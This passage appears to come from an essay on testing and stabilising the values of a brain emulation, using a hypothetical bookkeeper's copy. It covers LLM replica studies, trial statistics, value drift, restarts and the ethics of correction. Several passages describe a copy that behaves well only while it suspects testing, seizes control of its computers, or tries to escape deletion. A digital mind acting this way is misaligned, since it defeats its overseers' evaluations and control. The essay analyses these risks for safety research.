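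Dividing the replicas' accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, but it makes the replicas look better than they are, because even random guesses get some answers right. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to about 500 questions from 2,058 people. The replicas scored 71.7 per cent on questions that the researchers had held back, and people repeating their own answers scored 81.7 per cent, a ratio of 88 per cent. But random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, so the replicas covered only a little over half the distance between the score for guessing and the score for people repeating their own answers.

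The replicas also made some large errors that the average does not show. One question was whether to take a vaccine that had a 5 per cent chance of killing the recipient but prevented a flu that killed 10 per cent of those who caught it. About 45 per cent of the people refused, compared with 4 per cent of their replicas.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with the same people. The replicas scored 74.8 per cent for accuracy. Replicas that knew only 14 basic facts about each person, such as age, income and politics, scored 74.6 per cent, so hundreds of further answers had added almost nothing. The extra answers helped a little in telling people apart, but the correlation between people's answers and their replicas' was still only about 0.2.

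Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The replicas were not individual enough, leaned towards stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, misrepresented political views, and behaved more rationally than people do.

Park and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested the replicas on games in which the volunteers had divided real money, such as the dictator game:

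| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common survey answer, or average choice in each game | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Replica given basic facts about the person | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
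| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions. Seven were roughly half as large in replicas given both the interview and other survey answers as in replicas given only basic facts. The fullest replicas also agreed more with the person they were copying than with a generic replica, while those given only basic facts did not. But none of the replicas predicted people's choices in the games much better than guessing the average choice for everybody, and they still leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money.

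An emulation might do much better than the replicas, because it would reproduce the processes behind a person's choices instead of inferring them from a transcript. But the replicas show that a survey is a weak test of values. A program with no access to anyone's brain came within seven percentage points of people's own consistency on the survey, yet the extra information from the interviews did not help it predict how people would treat others when money was at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when they have something to gain or lose.

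Other researchers also caution against reading too much into these scores. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the famous result concerned recorded answers, and that nobody who knew the participants judged the replicas or followed them over time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every such replica "by design a lossy representation", whose behaviour could have come from a similar person. For the charity, that might be someone who shares the bookkeeper's opinions but would keep the double refund.

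An emulation project could use this weakness to check its tests before giving them to the copy. It could build a language-model replica from the bookkeeper's interviews and emails and give the replica the tests first. If the replica passes a test, a copy that had learned what she says but had not kept what makes her act on it could pass too.

### How many clean trials it would take

Suppose the trustees want to show that the copy would abuse their trust on fewer than one in 1,000 opportunities. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at just under 3,000 trials. So about 3,000 trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower. In general, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the rate, so showing that the rate was below one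 in a million would take about three million.

Even a very good copy could fail this test by bad luck. A copy that abused trust once in 10,000 opportunities would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the trustees allowed one failure, they would need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

A software copy could feasibly be put through this many trials. If each trial took ten minutes and the copy cost $40,000 an hour to run, as in the earlier estimate, 3,000 trials would cost $20 million. Staging temptations would also be much faster than waiting for natural ones, if real chances to steal were as rare as in the earlier example.

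The original could not take the same test. At ten staged temptations a day, it would take her ten months, and she would notice within a week that she was being tested. The project could therefore never measure her rate of dishonesty as precisely as the copy's. It might show that the copy was honest enough for the job, but not that the copy was as honest as she had been.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the copy will face. Suppose the testers wrote 30 kinds of temptation, with 100 variations of each, and a fault in the copy made it give in to every variation of some kinds and none of the others. The 3,000 trials would then provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. If the copy never gave in, the testers could conclude that it would resist at least nine in ten of the kinds of temptation they could think of, but not whether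 it would resist others.

### How a test can mislead

The copy would know that it was going to be tested, because it would remember the original agreeing to the plan. A dishonest copy could therefore behave well until the tests were over. Linssen and Koene note that test designers can check for exaggerated or inconsistent answers, which would catch a careless liar but probably not a patient one. The original's record has a similar flaw, because she also knew that someone was watching her. If both were honest under observation, the trustees would have learned only that the copy wants to look honest as much as she did.

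The makers could hide tests in the copy's ordinary work. They control everything it sees, so they could show it a false bank statement and later reset it to its state before the test. A copy that suspected this might treat every day as a possible test and behave well for as long as it was unsure. The danger would come when it could be certain that nobody was testing it, for example because it had already taken control of the computers it ran on.

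It is hard to test how a copy would behave when the stakes are very high. A project can offer the copy $100 or a forged invoice, but it would struggle to convince the copy of an intelligent bookkeeper that she had suddenly gained power over a country. Even if it succeeded, it couldn't compare her response with the original's, because nobody had ever made the original such an offer. The makers could raise the stakes in steps and see whether the copy's honesty weakened. But if it resisted $100, $10,000 and $1 million, they would still be guessing how it would respond to anything much larger.

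Even an honest copy may not warn its makers if something is wrong, because it may not know. In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. This is only indirect evidence, since many of the others may have been undecided.

In a 2012 experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues, volunteers filled in a survey about moral questions, and the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of some of the statements they had rated. When asked to explain their answers, about two thirds accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it. A copy whose values had changed might likewise defend its new values sincerely and believe it had always held them.

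The bookkeeper's sister might notice changes that the copy had missed. The project could show her pairs of answers, one from the original's recordings and one from the copy, and ask which was which. If she guessed no better than chance, that would be good evidence that the copy had kept the sides of the bookkeeper's character she had seen. It would be little evidence of how the copy behaved when alone with the charity's money.

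### Testing again after some months

In the earlier example, the copy with faulty learning had lost only 3 per cent of its reluctance to cut corners after a month, but almost a third after a year. One good result after a month would therefore mean very little, so the makers should look for a trend over many tests.

Testers would also need to know how much the original's answers drifted before the scan. The kidney studies covered only about two weeks, and even then each person's choices became less alike as the sessions grew further apart. A project that wants to judge its copy after a year should ideally record the original's answers for a year.

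The makers could save the copy's state on its first day and later retest that saved version alongside the copy that had been working. If both gave unexpected answers, the test had probably changed. If only the working copy did, its months at work had changed it. The makers could also start several copies from the same state and give them different jobs. If the copies changed in different ways, their experiences would be the likely cause, as they would be for a human. If all of them slowly became less honest, whatever job they did, the makers should suspect an error in the model.

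### Comparing what happens inside

A copy could give the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, it might remember the rules but lack the bookkeeper's shame. Recordings of her brain and body could help reveal this.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that modellers use some recordings of brain activity to set a model's parameters and hold back others to test the finished model. Linssen and Koene list many ways to compare the model's activity with the recordings, such as how often groups of neurons fire, how long they pause between signals and how far they act together. But they warn that researchers cannot yet read the meaning of these signals. A mismatch would show that the copy differed from the original, but not whether the difference affected its values. Detailed recordings from a human would also cover only tiny parts of the brain.

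Cruder measurements may be more useful. Researchers can easily measure a person's heart rate and sweating while she decides whether to keep a double refund. The patients with ventromedial damage described earlier did not sweat normally when they saw disturbing pictures, although they gave ordinary answers to most moral questions. The same measurements might expose a similar fault in the copy if its simulated body were good enough.

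Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to test how a model responds when it is disturbed. A single dose of a drug could be a safe way to disturb a human volunteer. The project might give the bookkeeper citalopram before the scan, record how it changed her choices, and then simulate the same dose in the copy. A copy that had only learned her usual answers would not be expected to change in the same way. If the copy's choices changed as hers had, that would be evidence that its serotonin system worked like hers. The makers could get this evidence without waiting for the copy to face a real temptation.

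## Keeping the values stable while the copy runs

Suppose the makers of the bookkeeper's copy recorded every detail that mattered, modelled it correctly and checked the result with months of tests. The copy's values could still change, because it would live in conditions she never faced. Its owners might also try to improve it, it might have to compete with other emulations, or someone might steal it.

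### What experience could do

A perfect copy would learn from experience as the original did, but its experience would be odd. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, the charity's eight-hour day would last 11 months for it. If the director took a minute to answer a question, the copy would wait nearly 17 hours. Even at five times human speed, the limit for present hardware in the estimate described earlier, a tenant's ten-second explanation would take 50 seconds to hear, and a copy of a patient woman might come to find the tenants unbearable.

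The makers could slow the copy down whenever it dealt with people, but then it would get less done. They could also give it company by running several emulations at the same speed. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so ten emulations at a hundred times human speed would cost about as much as one at a thousand times.

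A small group might be enough company for the copy. Human ancestors lived in small bands, and most people who spend a winter at an Antarctic research station cope, though many sleep badly and become irritable. But those winters last only months, and the copy might run for centuries. Its company would also influence it. If the copy spent nearly all its time with other emulations, it would learn from them what counts as normal, and might gradually stop caring about the tenants.

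The effect of a very long life is harder to guess. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable and conscientious, as older people tend to be. If he is right, some drift in their values would be welcome. But people may mellow partly because their bodies slow down or because they have families to look after, and a copy might have neither an aging body nor a family.

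Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to one set of conditions. In the book, emulations can no longer compete with younger ones after a few centuries of experience. In a Q&A for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put their useful career at perhaps one century. These are guesses about ability, and it's unclear how inflexibility would affect values. A rigid mind might keep all its scruples but fail to see that they applied to something new. If a career lasts a century, the 4,000 years of safety research that Salamon imagined would take 40 successive careers, and each generation of researchers would have to pass on its values as well as its results.

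### Restarting from a saved state

The simplest remedy for drift is for the makers to save the copy's state, let it work for a limited time, then delete the running copy and start again from the saved state. Salamon mentioned this as a way to keep someone's goals stable. Shulman suggested testing one saved state exhaustively, then using only copies that start from it and end before their values have time to diverge.

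If the bookkeeper's copy restarted every morning from the state that the testers had examined, it would never have more than a day to change. The results of 3,000 staged temptations would stay relevant for as long as the charity used that state. No human employee can offer this, because she keeps changing after her references are written.

The drawback is that the copy would not remember tenants from one day to the next, so it would handle a months-long rent dispute badly. For longer jobs, Shulman would save a new state once the copy had learned what it needed, then start each short piece of work from that state. But the new state would include anything else that had changed in the copy, so the makers would have to test it again. At the earlier estimate of $20 million for 3,000 trials, testing a new state every month would cost $240 million a year.

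Daily restarts would also rule out research that builds on years of thought, including most of the safety work meant to justify making emulations. They would prevent moral learning too, so the copy would keep the bookkeeper's opinions but could not improve them over time as she could. If it treated a tenant unfairly on Tuesday and regretted it, by Wednesday it would remember neither the act nor the regret.

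Hanson thinks short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of the work in an emulation economy anyway, mainly because they are cheap. An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the close of it. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Spurs cost a half or a third as much as workers who need sleep and leisure, but they give up the chance to learn from what they do. They can also protect secrets. For example, a spur could read every tenant's file, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then end.

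A longer-lived emulation still has to learn the job before the spurs branch off from it. In Hanson's forecast, most emulations have the experience of someone aged 50 or more. If the longer-lived emulation's values drifted while it gained that experience, every spur would inherit the change. However, emulations could see what their own future might be like by watching older copies of themselves in the same job, and the makers could use these older copies as a warning system. If a copy ten years ahead of the others began to take small bribes, the makers would know to retire the others sooner.

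Restarting could also give a copy a new motive to misbehave, because a copy that thought of deletion as death would have a reason every evening to try to escape. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. A spur's situation is worse, because nobody carries on with its memories of the day. The makers should ask the bookkeeper what she thinks of deletion before they scan her, though she might answer differently if she were due to be deleted that evening.

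A saved state preserves bad values as well as good ones. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army and police with billions of copies of one loyal person, and replace each copy before it had time to develop doubts. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

### Improving a copy by trial and error

Owners might want a copy cleverer than the original. They could use the method described earlier, repeatedly altering copies at random and keeping the one that did best on intelligence tests. Shulman describes a similar method for education, in which thousands or millions of copies learn in different ways and the most successful become the starting point for the next generation.

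Selecting copies for intelligence would not protect their values. The tests would remove copies whose thinking had got worse, but a copy that thought well and had lost some of its shame would pass. Weaker scruples might even raise a copy's score. A copy that no longer worried about the tenants would give the test more attention, and one willing to cheat might score higher still.

Even a small connection of this kind would matter a great deal over many rounds. Suppose each round tests 1,000 altered copies, the changes follow a bell curve, and an alteration typically moves a copy's scruples one point up or down. If scruples were unrelated to test scores, the changes would partly cancel out, and after 100 rounds the winner would typically be about 10 points from where it started, in either direction. But if higher scores tended slightly to go with weaker scruples, with a correlation of 0.1,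 the winner of each round would lose about a third of a point on average, adding up to about 32 points after 100 rounds.

Some people who expect emulation to come before other advanced AI have proposed leaving a long time between rounds, so that the improved copies can work out how the alterations affect values and how to make the next ones less damaging. The copies might eventually become clever enough to improve themselves with very little further drift. If they cut the loss per round by nine tenths after the first 10 rounds, the total loss after 100 rounds would be about 6 points instead of 32.

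The improved copies would be judging drift by values that had already drifted. A copy that had lost some of its concern for tenants might work hard to preserve what was left and see no reason to restore the rest. The makers could keep unaltered copies of the original running and let them veto changes, but these might not understand what the cleverer copies told them.

Slow rounds would also need cooperation. If each round lasted ten years for the copies, 100 rounds would take a year with the copies running at a thousand times human speed, and two centuries at five times. A rival with shorter rounds would finish far sooner, which is another reason to keep the technology under a single owner or regulator. Rivals could shorten their rounds only so far, because judging a mind's intelligence requires giving it time to attempt hard problems. Unaltered emulations could use that time to monitor it.

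A more cautious version would stop after a few rounds of alterations, while the copies were only a little cleverer than people, and have them design safe AI. That seems much better. If value is only moderately fragile, a small loss of scruples might still leave something most people could accept. However, the alterations might also strengthen the human capacity for cruelty.

### When competition decides which values survive

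A perfect copy might keep its values unchanged and still lose influence to copies with other values. The copies most likely to gain that influence would be those in what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for the group.

A superorganism's main advantage is that its members don't mind deletion. It could save one member at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also delete failed training experiments without argument. Because its members would share stable aims, they could keep valuable discoveries secret without relying on courts to punish leaks. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to avoid most of this.

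If emulations were cheap to copy, their owners would make more of them until wages had fallen to about the cost of the hardware. Even a modest advantage would then decide which emulations could afford to keep running, and the bookkeeper's copy might be unable to pay for its own computer even if it stayed as honest as ever. If a superorganism began with 1 per cent of the emulation population and grew 10 per cent a month faster than the rest, it would make up half the population after about four years and nine tenths after about six.

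The argument depends on free copying, a competitive market and laws that let owners or emulations delete copies. A country could restrict any of these, but Shulman expects a country without such restrictions to grow faster and perhaps to overpower it. He imagines a war in which the winner loses 90 per cent of its inhabitants. This would be a catastrophe for a population of self-interested individuals, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved states, so it might be much more willing to start the war.

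Self-sacrifice need not mean a loss of human values, as many soldiers and parents have shown. Whether it does depends on what the group wants. Shulman suggests that the best course may be to choose, test and educate the first emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms they form start with benevolent aims. He also thinks that groups able to trust one another could enforce treaties and end the competition before it did more damage. This makes the choice of the first templates even more important, since their descendants might set the terms.

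Bostrom described a worse result of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploaded minds handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that did it better, until the economy was very productive but nobody in it was conscious. In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, art and play may have survived in humans partly because they show other people how clever and healthy someone is. If emulations could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect them, those who still spent time on jokes would fall behind.

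Hanson expects much milder changes. He thinks minds are too complicated for anyone to remove a major human capacity without breaking something else, so emulations would keep the capacity for art, sex and parenting but be less inclined towards them. They would value work, honour and religion more than people in rich countries do now, and leisure and variety less. The features that help people deal with one another would last longest. He also thinks productive people tend to be happy, so most emulations would find their lives worth living.

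His reply is convincing about the early years, when nobody would know how to take a mind apart, but weaker over a longer period. Random alteration and selection do not require anyone to understand the brain, and engineers might eventually understand it anyway. Someone who wanted to preserve human values might also feel that a world with very little parenting or play had already lost a lot.

A patient mind might also keep its values by postponing them. An emulation that loved music could work as hard as its rivals now and listen to music once the competition was over, provided that the competition ended and its love of music survived centuries without any. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a policy coordinated across the whole world could stop the loss of such values, by changing which traits were rewarded. A charity could not do this just by taking good care of its own copy.

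### Tampering and theft

A thief would have to kidnap the bookkeeper herself, but could steal her emulation by copying a file. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind theft", because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, extract its secrets or use skills that somebody else had paid to develop. The thief could also restart the copy repeatedly, trying different threats and lies until one made it hand over the charity's passwords.

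An intruder might instead alter the copy and leave it in place. This is easier to detect if the copy restarts from a saved file, because the makers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anything in the file did, and check it before every restart. This check would not work on a copy that has been learning for months, since its connections are supposed to change.

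Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends heavily on whether defenders can beat attackers in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power. It is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal, because an army of stolen workers could then take over other people's machines to run on.

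Eckersley and Sandberg reach a similar conclusion about openness. Publishing the methods and software appears to make emulation safer if computers can be made secure, but may help attackers more if computers are bound to be insecure. They tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think that good security was possible. The break-in by OpenAI's agents described earlier makes that assumption harder to rely on. Publishing the software is also different from publishing someone's scan, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the bookkeeper.

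Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2014, because computing power has grown enormously and human emulation is still far away.

### Whether the makers may correct a copy

It would be outrageous to take most of these precautions with a human employee. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making a mind safe can easily conflict with treating it ethically. Their example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of people. The company tests Emma, erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. She lives through about 10 million subjective years of this before her first limited release.

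Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company plausibly commits. All of them could also happen to the bookkeeper's copy:

| Wrong | How the copy's makers might commit it |
|---|---|
| Creation | Making it only for its work, knowing how they will treat it |
| Destruction | Deleting it at the end of each day |
| Suffering | Testing whether its honesty survives grief or loneliness |
| Deception | Showing it false bank statements |
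| Brainwashing | Changing what it believes or wants without giving it reasons |
| Surveillance | Recording its thoughts |
| Exploitation | Making it work without fair pay or a real choice |
| Confinement | Keeping it on the charity's computers |
| Stunting | Preventing it from becoming more capable |
| Disenfranchisement | Giving it no say in the rules it lives under |

They add that an emulation might suffer in ways no human can imagine, so avoiding these ten would not be enough. They argue for a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone can explain how to treat them ethically, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

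Bradley and Saad's reply to makers who might deny that the copy is conscious is that certainty isn't necessary. They think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1 per cent, a project that deleted 10,000 versions of the bookkeeper would be taking a one in a hundred chance of killing 10,000 people.

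A company could also promise the copy a pleasant life in return. Bradley and Saad answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her on the nose. A happy life for the final version would also do nothing for the versions that the makers deleted along the way. Or the company could argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. If every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they feared. The excuse is stronger when the alternative is a real catastrophe, and weaker when a person could be hired to do the work, such as a charity's accounts.

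The bookkeeper's copy has one advantage over Emma, which is that the bookkeeper could consider restarts, hidden tests and repairs while she was alive, and refuse them. If she agreed, her copy would remember agreeing. Emma could not agree to the process that shaped her because she did not exist before it began, and any consent she gave later would be partly its product. People already consent to some deception in general terms. Employees, for example, may know that their firm sends fake emails to see who clicks on them. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality.

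But people can withdraw their consent, and if the copy is a different person from the original, the original could not consent on its behalf. The makers should therefore ask the copy for its consent as soon as it wakes, before they change anything, and accept a refusal.

How far the makers may go in correcting the copy's values should depend on what changed them. If a modelling error removed the copy's shame, restoring it would be much like treating an illness, and the original's recorded wishes would support doing so even if the copy no longer saw the point. But if the copy changed its mind after years of thinking about what it owes other copies, the original might have done the same, and reversing the change would destroy something the makers had meant to preserve.

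The hardest case is a fault that the original person also had, such as indifference to people outside her town. The makers could try to persuade the copy, as they might have tried to persuade her. Editing its brain instead would be brainwashing on Bradley and Saad's account, even for a good cause. The makers would also probably have to edit by trial and error, deleting the copies that went wrong.

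If the copy refused a correction, the makers could give it a job where the fault would do little harm, or pause it and keep the saved state. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, since someone has to guarantee that nobody will ever delete them. Pausing is still better than deletion, because the makers could later restart the copy and ask it again. The makers would have done better to notice the bookkeeper's indifference before scanning her and choose somebody else.
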